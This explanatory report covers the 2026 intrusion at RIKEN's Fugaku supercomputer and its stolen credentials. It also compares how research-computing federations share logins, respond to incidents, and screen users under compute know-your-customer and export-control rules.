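| 16 November, 17:55 | It reports to the privacy regulator | 73 |

The management keys mattered because the intruder had taken at least one of them. Science minister Yoshihiro Seki told reporters that his ministry learned on 14 November that someone had stolen a key giving administrator access to servers making up Fugaku, according to 日本時事新聞's *富岳不正アクセス、住所や電話番号も漏えい前提に 理研が第2報、外部接続の鍵430件* (2026). Until RIKEN blocked outside access, whoever held that key could probably have read far more than one user's files. Nobody has said publicly which servers the key opened or whether the intruder used it.

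RIKEN's two-day delay in warning its users is harder to defend than its twelve-hour delay in suspending the service. An intruder who copied a researcher's key on 10 November could have used it elsewhere for five days before the researcher heard anything. The Xinhua reporter 钱 (2026) noted in *日研究所承认“富岳”超算遭非法访问* that users began posting about the warning emails on X on 15 November, a day before RIKEN's public notice.

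### What the intruder learned about the users

According to the first notice, up to 4,597 people were affected. Of these, 4,222 were users of Fugaku, and the intruder may have taken their names, email addresses and user IDs. The other 375 used Rikyu, RIKEN's new supercomputer for AI research, and the notice listed names and email addresses for this group. RIKEN had registered both groups in the same login system, so a break-in on Fugaku's side exposed people who may never have run a job on Fugaku.

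Four days later, RIKEN added to its list of affected Fugaku data. It had searched its logs again, partly with AI, and found traces of access to users' postal addresses, employers and telephone numbers, according to GameBusiness.jp's *「富岳」不正アクセス、他機関につながる秘密鍵430件に持ち出しの痕跡* (2026). The intruder had also reached the records of identity checks, which show what type of document each user had presented. RIKEN found no sign that copies of the documents had leaked. It had seen no outside misuse of the information, but decided to act as though all of it had leaked.

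These records would help someone impersonate a colleague or a help desk, as an intruder once did on the American TeraGrid. RIKEN warned users not to open links or attachments in suspicious emails sent in its name.

The same national network may already have lost login records in 2021. Someone gained administrator rights on a temporary server at the University of Tokyo that managed accounts for the network, and had access from 15 September to 5 October, according to 東京大学情報基盤センター's *東京大学管理の HPCI 機材への不正アクセスについて* (2021), a notice from the university's computing centre. The server held about 400 user IDs with encrypted passwords, the encrypted passwords of three administrators, and 63 internet addresses from which users had connected. Such a server is a more valuable target than its size suggests because it manages accounts for many machines. The centre moved to a secured server, asked the affected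 users to change their passwords, and had found no further damage at that point.

### The 430 credentials

Researchers often move data directly from one supercomputer to another, and some keep the private key for the second machine in their home directory (personal storage area) on the first. The intruder went through some of these directories on Fugaku. RIKEN found signs that someone had gathered and moved 430 credentials for outside systems. Of these, 233 were private keys without a passphrase, which a thief could use immediately, and 197 were private keys with one.

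After the attacks of May 2020, supercomputing centres in Germany and Britain told their users to protect keys with passphrases. Six years later, more than half of the keys taken from Fugaku had no passphrase. These keys are not a random sample, since an intruder may prefer unprotected ones, but they suggest that advice alone is unreliable.

RIKEN cancelled every user's keys to Fugaku on 15 November, but it could not cancel the 430 credentials because they open machines that belong to other organisations. Each credential's owner has to cancel the old key everywhere it is accepted and have a new one issued. RIKEN has been asking the owners individually to do this, which takes time and depends on them reading their email.

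RIKEN disclosed in its first notice that the intruder had already used some of the credentials to try to connect to other systems, and by 20 November it had confirmed traces of outside connections. It has not named the systems or said whether any of the attempts succeeded. By 3 December it had found no other misuse of the credentials. For the rest of the network, the most important open question is whether the intruder breached only Fugaku or went on to other sites. A login with a stolen key looks valid, so operators at another site may not detect a problem until they compare their records with RIKEN's.

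On the day the break-in became public, Kyoto University's computing institute decided to switch on multi-factor authentication to stop anyone using keys from Fugaku to enter the university's own supercomputer, 凤凰网 reports. This protects accounts even before users replace their keys, including the accounts of researchers who never gave their key a passphrase. It could not undo anything the intruder might have done with a key in the preceding six days. Kyoto's quick adoption of the measure suggests that much of the technology was already in place and that the university could have required it earlier.

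RIKEN's *スーパーコンピュータ「富岳」セキュリティホワイトペーパー* (2021) makes the centre responsible for protecting the hardware, storage, system software and network, and users responsible for their own data, accounts and credentials. This division is reasonable, but it did not protect the 430 credentials. Their owners had put them on RIKEN's storage, some without a passphrase, and an intruder reached them through RIKEN's network. Neither side could have prevented all the damage alone, but a centre can search its own storage for unprotected keys or forbid users to keep them there.

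### Did research files or models leave?

Nobody has published enough to answer this. RIKEN says users' research files may have left Fugaku, but in December it said it had so far confirmed no concrete evidence that research results had leaked. This is limited reassurance because the intruder tampered with some of the servers that investigators must examine. RIKEN is preserving evidence from the compromised servers for specialist analysis, so its findings may change.

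The published accounts do not treat trained models separately. Model weights in a user's directory would presumably count as research data, and their owner would have no more information than the owner of a weather simulation. Investigators may find the theft of a large model's weights easier to detect than the theft of a private key, which is small enough to leave unnoticed among ordinary traffic. A transfer as large as the weights should show in network records, provided that RIKEN kept them somewhere the intruder could not alter. The reports on RIKEN's findings give no figure for how much data left.

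Rikyu makes the gap more serious, because a machine built for AI is likely to hold valuable models. It has 1,600 Nvidia B200 GPUs and began full operation on 14 October, less than a month before the intrusion. RIKEN uses it for its own research and for projects from two ministry programmes, and outside users pay 300 yen per GPU hour.

News reports differ on whether the intruder reached Rikyu's files. Jiji Press reported that research data stored by users of both supercomputers may have leaked. 日本時事新聞, which covered the same notice in more detail, reported that the exposed files were in home directories on Fugaku and listed only names and email addresses for Rikyu's users. The second report is probably more exact. But RIKEN's first notice did not mention whether Rikyu had stayed in service, and the details in its second notice concerned only Fugaku's users. A researcher who trained a model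 on Rikyu that autumn therefore had little public information for judging whether someone had copied it.

### The price of restarting

Three weeks after the shutdown, Fugaku was still out of service and RIKEN had set no date for its return. RIKEN will decide on a date once it has separated public services from the management network, rebuilt the affected servers and revised the network layout. It also plans to use AI in its defences. Because an outside company maintains the operating systems, RIKEN is reviewing who does what in an emergency, which may shorten the delays in the table above. It has promised a reform plan and an investigating committee with outside experts, and has briefed the police in two prefectures.

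These conditions are sensible, but meeting them keeps researchers off Fugaku, which can supply about 3.8 million node hours a day. Each day of the shutdown deprives them of nearly as much computing as the weather project, which had one of the larger grants, was due to receive in a year. In 2020 Bath's cluster returned after nine days with the intruder's method still unknown. RIKEN has chosen to stay closed for longer and rebuild, which is more disruptive at first but gives users a better reason to trust the machine afterwards.

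Low spending on security may explain part of the weakness. Fugaku's operating budget for the 2026 financial year is about 14 billion yen ($88 million), of which some 13 billion goes on electricity, utilities and other running costs. RIKEN told Nikkei Asia that the budget includes security, but that the amount spent on it is small compared with those costs. RIKEN had also been making the machine easier for outside researchers to use, with better data exchange over the network, and each such service also has to be protected. Seki, the minister, wants to apply the lessons to research computing across the country.

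### Patching within a day

Earlier the same year, other Japanese centres had handled a different kind of danger well. On 30 April, the operators of TSUBAME4, the supercomputer at the Institute of Science Tokyo, closed its login node and web portal to deal with a security vulnerability. Logins resumed at 10:00 the next day and all compute nodes were back by 16:15, according to TSUBAME4's *Notice of Login Node and Open OnDemand Suspension* (2026). The centre later told users how to request compensation for affected jobs.

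Hokkaido University closed its own system to users on the morning of 1 May because of what it called a "critical vulnerability". It reopened the system two and a quarter hours later, ahead of schedule, according to its *Notice of Emergency Supercomputer Maintenance (May 1, 2026)* (2026). Staff disconnected all logged-in users and ended interactive sessions, but left queued and running batch jobs alone. The timing suggests that both centres were responding to the same flaw, although they described it only in general terms and neither reported an intrusion.

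Both centres acted far faster than Bath, which made yearly updates before the 2020 attack. Hokkaido's approach shows that a centre can sometimes block user access for a morning without discarding the work already on its system.

Sometimes there is no finished fix to install. On 25 May, Hokkaido University switched off five tools that programmers use to find errors in their code or measure its speed, as a temporary defence against a vulnerability (*Regarding Temporary Restrictions on Certain Functions Due to Supercomputer Vulnerability Mitigation*, 2026). It could not tell users when the tools would return. Few people on an office network would notice such a restriction, but researchers who write their own programs depend on these tools, so the defence hindered honest users for as long as it lasted.

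Fast patching is worth this drawback because intruders in earlier waves usually gained administrator rights through flaws that already had a patch. However, it would not have fixed the settings at Fugaku.

### Were the attackers using AI?

RIKEN has not attributed the Fugaku intrusion to AI, and the reports identify no culprit. The only use of AI they document in the case is by RIKEN itself, to search its logs.

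After a series of data leaks elsewhere, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office warned businesses on 5 November, five days before the intruder entered Fugaku. It believed that attackers were examining public websites on a large scale and were very likely using AI to study targets and break into them, 日本時事新聞 reports. Some had got in through administration pages open to the internet, or through functions that their owners had never meant to make public. The office advised organisations to check what outsiders could reach and to keep it to a minimum. The news site added in its headline that attackers might be combining weaknesses that each looked low-risk.

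Fugaku fits this description closely, with its public page and unlucky combination of settings. The resemblance doesn't show how the intruder worked, because a patient person could have found the same route.

The warning matters to a federation regardless of who broke into Fugaku. The tedium of testing how dozens of ordinary settings interact has protected many badly arranged networks. If AI removes that tedium, attackers can examine every status page, portal and login service in a federation, including those that a small site set up years ago and forgot. Defenders can run the same checks on their own systems, but each site has to find the staff and money to do so. A senior official at Japan's science ministry told Nikkei Asia that the country had been strengthening its defences for two or three years, but that threats had grown so much faster in recent months that adding to existing measures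 would no longer be enough.

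## How do independent sites share logins and respond together?

RIKEN took nearly two days to warn the other organisations in Japan's supercomputing network about the break-in at Fugaku. Academic networks in Europe and the United States have built shared logins, contact lists and emergency procedures to shorten such delays. These arrangements help sites contact each other and trace an intruder, but no central office can make every site block a dangerous user.

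### Logging in through a home university

Universities and research services form identity federations, whose members accept each other's statements about who a user is. Britain has one, the United States has InCommon, and eduGAIN links the national federations worldwide. A researcher at a British university logs in to Isambard-AI as follows.

1. The researcher opens the Isambard web portal and picks their university from a list. The portal sends the browser to the university's own login page.
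2. The university checks the password and, in many cases, a second proof such as a code from a phone app.
3. The university sends back a digitally signed statement that this person has logged in. It travels through MyAccessID, a shared European login service.
4. The receiving service checks the signature against a list of members' public keys, which the identity federation publishes and signs.
5. The portal receives the researcher's name, institution and email address, according to *Isambard-AI*. If it finds no matching account, it opens one and asks the researcher to accept the terms of use.
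6. To reach the supercomputer itself, the researcher repeats the login and receives a signed SSH certificate, which the login nodes accept.

Each party sees only part of what the researcher does.

| Party | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Home university | The password check, and when and from where the user logged in | The project's jobs and files |
| Shared login service | Which university vouched for the user, and for which service | The password, the jobs and the files |
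| Computing site | The user's name, institution and email address, and their logins, jobs and files | The password, the security of the user's laptop, and the user's activity at other sites |

Some universities reveal even less. *Securing HPC using Federated Authentication* (Prout, Arcand and colleagues, 2019) describes opening a supercomputing portal at MIT to InCommon's members, then more than 1,000. Many universities, worried about their users' privacy, confirmed only that a valid user had logged in, not who it was. About a third of the universities in InCommon automatically released names to approved research services. MIT's staff had to ask the others one by one, and each request took at most a few days. A site that accepted anonymous logins would have trouble tracing an intruder, so it needs to arrange to receive names before it opens accounts.

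Federated login also gives a site security benefits it would struggle to match alone. When a researcher leaves the university, their login stops working, whereas an SSH key keeps working until someone removes it. Prout and colleagues add that people are more likely to notice misuse of an account they use every day. Their site also benefited from the multi-factor authentication that many universities already required.

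When sites share logins, one stolen university login may open accounts at several of them. A valid login shows only that some organisation vouched for the user. *Security Service Challenge SSC-23.03, challenging incident response of CMS resources* (Crooks, Gabriel and Ellis, 2023) describes a 2023 security drill in which the organisers invented a person, obtained an identity for them with help from Germany's identity federation, and enrolled them in a group with access to cloud computing.

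### Sirtfi: a contact address and a duty to warn

Identity federations' shared directories originally listed contacts for billing and technical help but none for security, and members had no standard way to reach each other's incident response teams, according to AARC, a European project on research logins. AARC helped develop a set of common rules called Sirtfi to fix this.

The current version, *A Security Incident Response Trust Framework for Federated Identity (Sirtfi)* (2022), requires every participant to publish a security contact and help other participants during an incident. Participants must also install security fixes, be able to suspend a user, and keep records that show who did what, where and when. The first version required them only to respond to requests for help, while the current one also requires them to warn other participants when an investigation suggests that those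 participants are involved.

Participants assess themselves, with no outside audit or compulsory renewal. The rules require action "in a timely manner" but set no number of hours, and each organisation decides how long to keep its records. These light requirements probably made it easier for many organisations to join, but they also make a declaration of compliance weak evidence that someone will answer at night. The eduGAIN response team (eduGAIN CSIRT) tested this by messaging 48 participants and reported the results in January 2024. It received 30 answers within four hours and 34 within a day, but 12 participants did not react during the five-day test.

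### The European response team

The European federation EGI has stricter rules and a central team to apply them. A site that discovers a suspected incident has four hours to tell the team and a day to isolate the affected machines, according to EGI's incident procedure. Staff should leave the machines running, because switching them off could destroy evidence. They must act on the team's requests within four working hours and send a final report within a month of resolving the incident. IRIS (2021), a British federation for research computing, also gives its sites four hours to report.

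EGI counts these times in normal local working hours unless a site has agreed otherwise. A site that finds an intruder on Friday evening could therefore wait until Monday to report it.

EGI also sets minimum periods for keeping records, where local law allows. Sites must be able to trace successful SSH logins and the origin of jobs for the six months before an incident was discovered, and activity on other services for three months. Six months of records would have covered the attack on Bath many times over, but might not have included the first login by the operators of Kobalos, stealthy malware that ESET described more than a year after its earliest traces.

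The central team, EGI CSIRT, has procedures for banning a user, a group or a whole collaboration, and for suspending a site. To ban a user, it adds the person's identity to a list on a server at CERN. National servers copy the list, sites collect it from them, and the sites' systems then refuse the user automatically, according to Brillault (2016) in *Emergency Suspension List*. Removing the identity restores access in the same way. EGI reserves the list for security incidents. A site that ignores a warning about a critical vulnerability risks suspension, according to Gabriel and Nixon (2013) in *Security Challenges in Distributed Environments*.

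### What the drills found

EGI tests how quickly sites' security contacts respond. In 2018 it emailed 272 of them and asked each to click a link. EGI CSIRT's *Assessment of the incident response processes in a Distributed Infrastructure* (2019) reports that 66 per cent had done so within an hour and 79 per cent within four hours. After a day, 14 per cent still had not. An intruder who moves between sites in minutes would have had plenty of time to act at the slowest sites.

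In March 2019 the team simulated the theft of a login from a member of LHCb, a physics collaboration at CERN. The exercise involved 62 sites, more than a typical real incident, according to *SSC-19.03* (2019), an account by the French computing centre CC-IN2P3. The organisers began submitting jobs with imitation malware on 11 March and announced the exercise the next day. One site reported unusual activity on 13 March and another on 14 March. EGI's general alert went out only on the afternoon of 15 March.

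Within five minutes, sites were blocking the account that seemed responsible, which LHCb used to submit jobs for all its members. LHCb sends out placeholder jobs under this account, and each placeholder then fetches a member's real work. Blocking the account shut out the whole collaboration, and about an hour passed before sites realized this. CC-IN2P3 also reports that communication between EGI's team and LHCb's was inadequate. In its procedure, EGI now tells sites not to block such shared accounts immediately unless there is an emergency, a serious risk or no response from the collaboration. An AI service that ran many researchers' jobs under one account would create the same problem.

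The 2023 drill was more complicated, involving 58 computing centres and four organisations, including EGI, its American counterpart OSG, and CMS, another collaboration at CERN. The defenders had to block two credentials that gave access through 141 gateways. Two people coordinated the whole response, which Crooks and colleagues call "heavily understaffed". EGI's central suspension system worked at sites that had installed it, but OSG was not part of it. EGI and OSG also had no clear way to hand over work to each other, so they needed daily meetings to coordinate.

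In the same drill, virtual machines started by the invented person kept running for a significant time after the organisation that had issued the person's identity cancelled it. Cancelling a login stops someone from logging in again, but staff still have to find and end any work still running. Otherwise, a dangerous AI training run could continue for days after its owner had lost access.

### The American arrangements

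American research computing has relied more on advice and voluntary cooperation. The National Science Foundation began funding Trusted CI, a centre of security expertise for science projects, in 2012. *Trusted CI Experiences in Cybersecurity and Service to Open Science* (Adams, Avila and colleagues, 2019) reports that by 2019 the centre had assisted more than 250 projects with reviews, training and an annual conference. Small projects benefit most, because few of them can hire a security specialist. But Trusted CI depends on its clients to act on its recommendations, and Adams and colleagues often found that a project had no staff or budget to do so. Some projects were also reluctant to share information about their security.

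ACCESS, the programme that has allocated time on NSF-funded supercomputers since 2022, and NAIRR both rely on machines run by other organisations, whose staff have to respond first to a break-in. The published functions of NAIRR's new operations centre do not include incident response, so it is unclear who would take the role of EGI's central team if an intruder moved from a university supercomputer to one of NAIRR's commercial clouds.

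The common rules for logins that pass through universities are again Sirtfi's, which InCommon includes in its basic requirements for members. InCommon practises them in a yearly exercise. *In Federation Security Incidents, You Alone Are Not Enough* (Lewis, 2025) describes the November 2025 exercise, in which 13 security teams spent five days on a fictional scenario where activists break into a medical research project and tamper with its language models. The teams had to trace altered research data, an insider, and an account that belonged to no real person.

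Lewis, who chaired the planning group for InCommon's Sirtfi exercise, saw teams hesitate to share information outside their own organisations even when they were using Sirtfi. The teams also disagreed about two labels that limit how far a recipient may pass on a warning, which sometimes kept critical information from other teams. Boateng and Roy (2026), in *Bridging Federated Incident Response Gaps Through InCommon's SIRTFI Exercise*, conclude that declaring compliance does not automatically create trust. They also found gaps between the staff who manage logins and the staff who handle security, often within one university. Lewis's group planned another exercise for November 2026.

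### Would this have helped Bath?

The events that James Davenport logged at Bath in May 2020 are a good test of these arrangements. ARCHER's operators heard of the danger from Jülich only through a manufacturer's staff. Sirtfi did not then require participants to warn each other. Its current version does, if both sites participate and the investigators know that the other site is involved. But the intruders used SSH keys, which bypass university logins. A cluster that accepts such keys may never have joined an identity federation, and its staff would then not be in the directory.

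Several of Bath's problems arose inside the university, where rules between sites help little. On the Friday, a message from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the mailing list for supercomputing staff, and Davenport had to forward it to Bath's IT security manager, who would not otherwise have seen it. The head of research heard about the attack as a rumour, a week after the team began work, and the university's chief executive was "pretty angry" at how little information had reached senior management. The incident response team for British universities also asked Bath for many details, most of which the response team already had. A single case record for each incident, as in EGI's procedure, might have prevented that duplication.

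Davenport wants a "national rethink on emergency comms". A directory of contacts would only partly help, because Bath's mail system marked the incident team's messages as spam. Email also slows the exchange of technical clues, such as the names of an intruder's files. Crooks and colleagues say EGI used to delay sending new clues because too many messages would overwhelm the sites. In the 2023 drill they tried a platform that can send clues directly to sites' monitoring systems. Direct delivery would suit a small site like Bath, which received its first clues two minutes before midnight, but the site would still need a monitoring system and someone to run it.

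### Replacing the permanent key

Sites can also rely less on fast warnings by making stolen credentials less useful. Permanent SSH keys are the main target for reform. Sites cannot enforce passphrases on them, so the University of Sheffield responded to the 2020 attacks by restricting where keys would work. According to *Securely accessing remote Linux machines* (Furnass, 2020), one of its clusters stopped accepting keys from outside the campus unless the user first connected through the university's private network. Furnass also told users not to copy private keys to remote machines, the habit that later exposed 430 credentials at Fugaku.

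Multi-factor authentication, which Kyoto University adopted after the Fugaku break-in, gives more protection because a stolen key or password is no longer enough to log in. It helps less if the thief controls the researcher's laptop, because the thief can wait for the researcher to log in and then use the open connection.

Short-lived certificates limit how long a thief can use a stolen credential. The user logs in through the university, and a signing service then certifies the user's key for a fixed period. The login nodes trust the signing service, so they do not need to store a permanent key for each user. If the 430 credentials on Fugaku had been 12-hour certificates like Isambard-AI's, all of them would have expired before RIKEN emailed its users. The intruder could still have used the most recently issued ones immediately.

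Users rarely change their habits without a deadline. The University of Toronto moved one of its supercomputers from passwords to SSH keys in the winter of 2021–22 and held drop-in sessions to help. The share of users with keys rose from 38 per cent in early October to 89 per cent in mid-January, according to *Cybersecurity Training for Users of Remote Computing* (Ponce and van Zon, 2023). Training accounted for most of the increase, but the share reached 100 per cent only when the university switched passwords off. Bristol has since replaced the type of credential that Toronto was adopting, which shows how quickly good practice in this field goes out of date.

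### Isambard-AI's zero-trust design

Isambard-AI follows the principle of zero trust, which treats no part of the network as safe and requires proof of identity for every request. The signed certificate is only the outermost of these checks. On many older networks, an intruder who gets past the outer defences can reach other internal machines with few further checks.

Bristol's designers divided the system into zones. Researchers enter through an access zone containing the login nodes and web notebooks. Administrators use a separate route, and staff who also do research have a user account and separate accounts for administrative roles. Each role gives access only to the systems it needs, and only for a limited time. Services also have to identify themselves to one another. Logs go to a security service outside the machine, which makes it harder for an intruder to erase them.

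In a system like this, someone who gains control of a public status page, such as the one at Fugaku, should not gain access to anything else. That depends on configuring the system's many separate checks correctly. Bristol's descriptions cover the system's design but not how it has performed against a real intruder.

Bristol has open-sourced the programs that issue certificates and connect the portal to the machines, and organisations elsewhere already use them, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. This saves other sites from having to write their own, but a flaw in the shared code would affect every site that adopted it.

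### The researchers' objection

On 26 May 2020, while most of the affected British systems were still down, 28 people who support research software met to discuss multi-factor authentication. Some asked whether it was "overkill" and might "stymie research", according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). Programs that manage large sets of jobs log in to a supercomputer repeatedly, as do tools for big data transfers, and nobody is there to type a code each time.

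Work at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory shows how much science depends on such automation. *LBNL Superfacility Project Report* (Bard, Snavely and colleagues, 2022) describes work with eight research teams, five of which demonstrated systems that analyse data from distant instruments without routine human help. A telescope in Arizona sends images to the laboratory's supercomputers every night, and the astronomers want results by morning. Data from a dark matter detector need analysis around the clock. Before the project, a member of the supercomputing staff had to be present to supervise the data from an X-ray laser.

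People at the British meeting replied that American centres already used multi-factor authentication widely, and that a program can make many requests over one connection that the user has opened with a code. A centre can also issue temporary keys after a single full login, or run the workflow program on a machine inside its own defences so that the program does not have to log in from outside. Bard and colleagues themselves listed federated identity among the tools for their automated systems, which suggests that modern logins and automation can coexist.

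These workarounds answer the claim that the reforms make automation impossible, but each brings back some of the original risk. Anyone who controls the researcher's computer can use the open connection. A workflow program inside the centre needs its own lasting access, which the centre must guard. Even Isambard-AI's certificates cause trouble for an outside program that has to log in again after twelve hours.

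This disrupts AI training less than it disrupts astronomy, because a running job needs no new login. It mainly inconveniences teams that upload large datasets or copy checkpoints to another site. Checkpoints contain the model weights, so they are the files a thief would want.

### Who can shut a user out?

EGI can put a user on its central list, but each computing centre ultimately decides whether to grant access, according to *IT Security Training for Distributed Infrastructures* (Gabriel, 2026), a review by a long-standing member of the response team. Some centres lacked staff who knew how to use the blocking tools. The people who run academic machines are often scientists who also look after computers. Gabriel reports that containment during the drills seriously reduced computing availability.

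The best argument for central control is speed, since one entry on a list can close hundreds of accounts while local staff are asleep. Central control also makes mistakes easier to undo. Gabriel considers the power to lift a suspension centrally as important as the power to impose one, because a cleared user might otherwise have to persuade dozens of sites, one by one, to restore access.

Sites have good reasons to keep the final decision on suspensions. They are responsible for their own machines, and they can see what else a suspension would stop. A suspect may also be innocent. GÉANT, the organisation of European research networks, reminds investigators that a user who appears malicious may be a victim of identity theft. On an AI network, a mistaken suspension in the last week of a three-month grant could make a team lose its whole project.

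In Britain, the government approves projects and can audit them on demand, while each provider sets its own terms and controls access to its own machines. Britain's AI portal handled about 900 projects and 2,000 users between July 2025 and February 2026, according to Alam (2026) in *AIRRPORT*. Bristol and Cambridge are the only providers, so staff can settle an urgent case by telephone. That will become harder when the planned cloud companies join, and the shared helpdesk was still under development in February.

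EGI's central suspension list for Europe is becoming less effective because it identifies people by the name on a long-lived certificate, while research networks are moving to short-lived digital passes called tokens. *Central suspension + token based workflows*, a discussion paper for the physics grid, calls central suspension "essential" and asks how to achieve it with tokens and who needs to take part. Better software will not settle the second question. OSG was outside EGI's suspension system during the 2023 drill, so a user EGI had blocked across Europe could have kept working at American sites until staff there decided to act.

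## How are users and projects screened before they get computing time?

Operators can suspend users after something goes wrong, but they can also prevent misuse earlier, when they decide who gets computing time. Public networks decide mainly on scientific merit and where the applicant works. Most customers of commercial clouds only have to pay. Since 2021 the US government has tried several ways to make cloud companies verify their customers' identities, largely to keep Chinese organisations from using American chips remotely.

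### What the public networks ask

The main sources for the American network's entry rules are the NAIRR Pilot instructions and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*, both from the pilot phase. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* covers the European network. In Britain, UKRI, the national research funder, publishes the calls for the AI Research Resource.

| | NAIRR (pilot) | EuroHPC AI Factories | UK AI Research Resource |
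|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | US-based researchers and educators, including those at start-ups and public agencies | Organisations in listed countries, some of them outside the EU, such as Tunisia and Ukraine | Researchers with a long enough employment contract; smaller companies through their own route |
| What they submit | A description of up to three pages | An online form, with conditions that vary by call | An online form and, for large grants, a scored application |
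| Timing | Monthly decisions | A few days for start-ups; a deadline about every two months for AI in science | About five weeks from the deadline to the earliest start in the 2026 open-access call |
| Checks beyond merit | Each machine's own eligibility rules | A stated focus on "ethical" AI in the science call | Due diligence on partners and risks |

Most of these rules are meant to share a scarce resource fairly. The American programme ACCESS uses merit review to ensure "the most efficient and effective use" of the machines. NAIRR Pilot (2025) explained to applicants why reviewers commonly reject proposals, and its examples concerned estimates of how much computing a project would need. Those estimates also help somewhat with security, because a site can compare them with what the project later uses.

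The American format gives reviewers little information for judging whether a project is dangerous. Requests are three pages long, and applicants must leave out anything proprietary because staff from several sites read them. A reviewer may also be a supercomputing specialist who knows little about the project's field.

EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025) has a more explicit ethical aim, offering support for large language models and other generative AI "with a focus on ethical" work. Users of the AI Factories also agree to acknowledge the network in their publications, help to publicise it and submit a report when the project ends. EuroHPC can learn from the report what a project achieved, but only after the model has been built.

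British applicants face more direct questions about security. They must name every team member who will use the machine and complete a section on "trusted research and innovation", the funder's term for managing the risks of collaboration, especially with partners abroad. According to UKRI, the assessors who score the science do not score this section. Other staff may still act on a worrying answer.

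The British grant terms leave much of the screening to the organisation that holds the grant. Under UKRI's *Schedule 1*, the organisation must carry out due diligence and watch for changes that might alter the risk to the project "and its potential usages". It must deal with any risk it finds before the affected work starts or continues. It must also report changes in its ownership that affect its eligibility. This is sensible, because a university knows its own partners better than a funder does. It works less well if the organisation itself poses the risk, as with a start-up whose owners want to hide where their money comes from.

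The terms of use that users accept give a site clear grounds for closing an account and remind honest users of the rules, but they do not stop anyone who is willing to lie.

### Borrowing from the banks

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check large AI customers much as banks check theirs. A cloud company already knows from its billing records how much computing each customer uses. When a customer approached the amount needed to train a model such as GPT-4, the company would have to verify the customer's registration, directors and ultimate owners. It would also ask for a general account of what the computing was for.

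The company would then watch for changes, such as a customer who had bought computing to run a finished model but seemed to be training a new one. It would report customers who matched warning signs set by the government. Egan and Heim suggest signs such as unclear funding, large data transfers to or from a country of concern, and senior managers affiliated with research institutions there.

They set the threshold high so that only a handful of developers would face the full checks. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and the largest British grant would fall well below that level. A public network that copied the scheme and its threshold would therefore check almost none of its users.

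Egan and Heim also wanted providers to confirm that each customer was a legitimate legal entity, partly to prevent an AI system from acquiring computing power for itself. Public networks have a similar safeguard when a university vouches for each user. This safeguard can fail, as European security staff showed in 2023 by enrolling an invented person during a drill.

Screening could fail in some of the ways that US bank reporting rules did. Banks largely ignored their reporting duties until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, and some customers split their transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit. An AI developer might similarly spread a project over several clouds. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but US competition law may restrict such sharing between rivals. Sites in a public federation are not commercial rivals in the same way, so they should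 find it easier to compare allocations and identify projects that hold them at more than one site.

### The draft rule of 2024

The US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of all foreign customers, regardless of account size. The department based the proposal on two presidential orders, one from the last days of Donald Trump's first term and one from Joe Biden.

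The draft would also have required a provider to notify the department if it knew that a foreign customer's transaction could result in the training of a large AI model useful for malicious cyber activity. Knowing included being aware of a high probability, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements*, an analysis by the law firm Gibson Dunn. Cloud companies would therefore have had to judge a model's possible uses before anyone had trained it.

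The consultation closed on 29 April 2024. At the time, Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, expected final rules by the end of the year, but the government did not issue them. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the draft was still only a proposal that March, according to *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. Even if the government had adopted it, the rule would probably have affected few people on NAIRR, because NAIRR admits researchers based in the United States.

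In the spring of 2026, cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers, according to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a comment in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute. The comment's main example is Shenzhen University, which used Amazon's cloud to rent Nvidia chips that Chinese buyers could not legally purchase. Reuters journalists discovered this only by searching Chinese procurement documents. By that spring, the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the Senate was considering it.

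### The American rule of November 2026

The government then acted through its existing controls on chips. American rules already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, has extended this requirement since 19 November 2026. Exporters now also need a licence to send the chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant volume of computing to such companies. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

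A supply is "significant" above 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of how fast chips calculate. One Nvidia H100, the type of processor in Isambard-AI, provides about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s.

A data centre that begins to supply Chinese companies above the limit also needs a licence, even if it bought its chips long before and had no part in the original export, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that shops and social media companies use.

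Data centres and chip exporters must investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers, which is in effect a know-your-customer check. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security had already required applicants for certain chip licences to list remote users linked to China, Russia and several other countries. Neither requirement would reveal whether an American or British customer was training a dangerous model.

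Egan and Heim had advised against a complete ban on Chinese use of American clouds. They expected a ban to drive customers away from American companies and encourage China to build its own alternatives, so they preferred limits on particular organisations and large amounts of computing. The new rule goes further than they proposed but is not a complete ban, because officials will consider each licence application individually.

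### How far the rule reaches public machines

Research networks can no longer assume that the computing time they share is exempt from export controls. In 2009 and again in 2014, the US export-control office advised that supplying computing power through a grid or cloud did not fall under its rules. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, explains that the new rule narrows this exemption but does not abolish it. An academic grid could previously give foreign partners time on chips that it could not have shipped to them, but doing so above the new limit may now require a licence.

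The rule is aimed at data centres outside the United States, so it matters more to Bristol or a European site than to most of NAIRR. Few academic projects will come close to the limit. The largest British open-access grant would keep about 320 GPUs busy, which is less than half the limit, and only computing supplied to organisations from the listed countries counts towards it. Computing used by a Chinese student working for a British university should not count, because the test is where the organisation has its headquarters. Sites that serve industry have more to check, since a European start-up may have a Chinese parent company.

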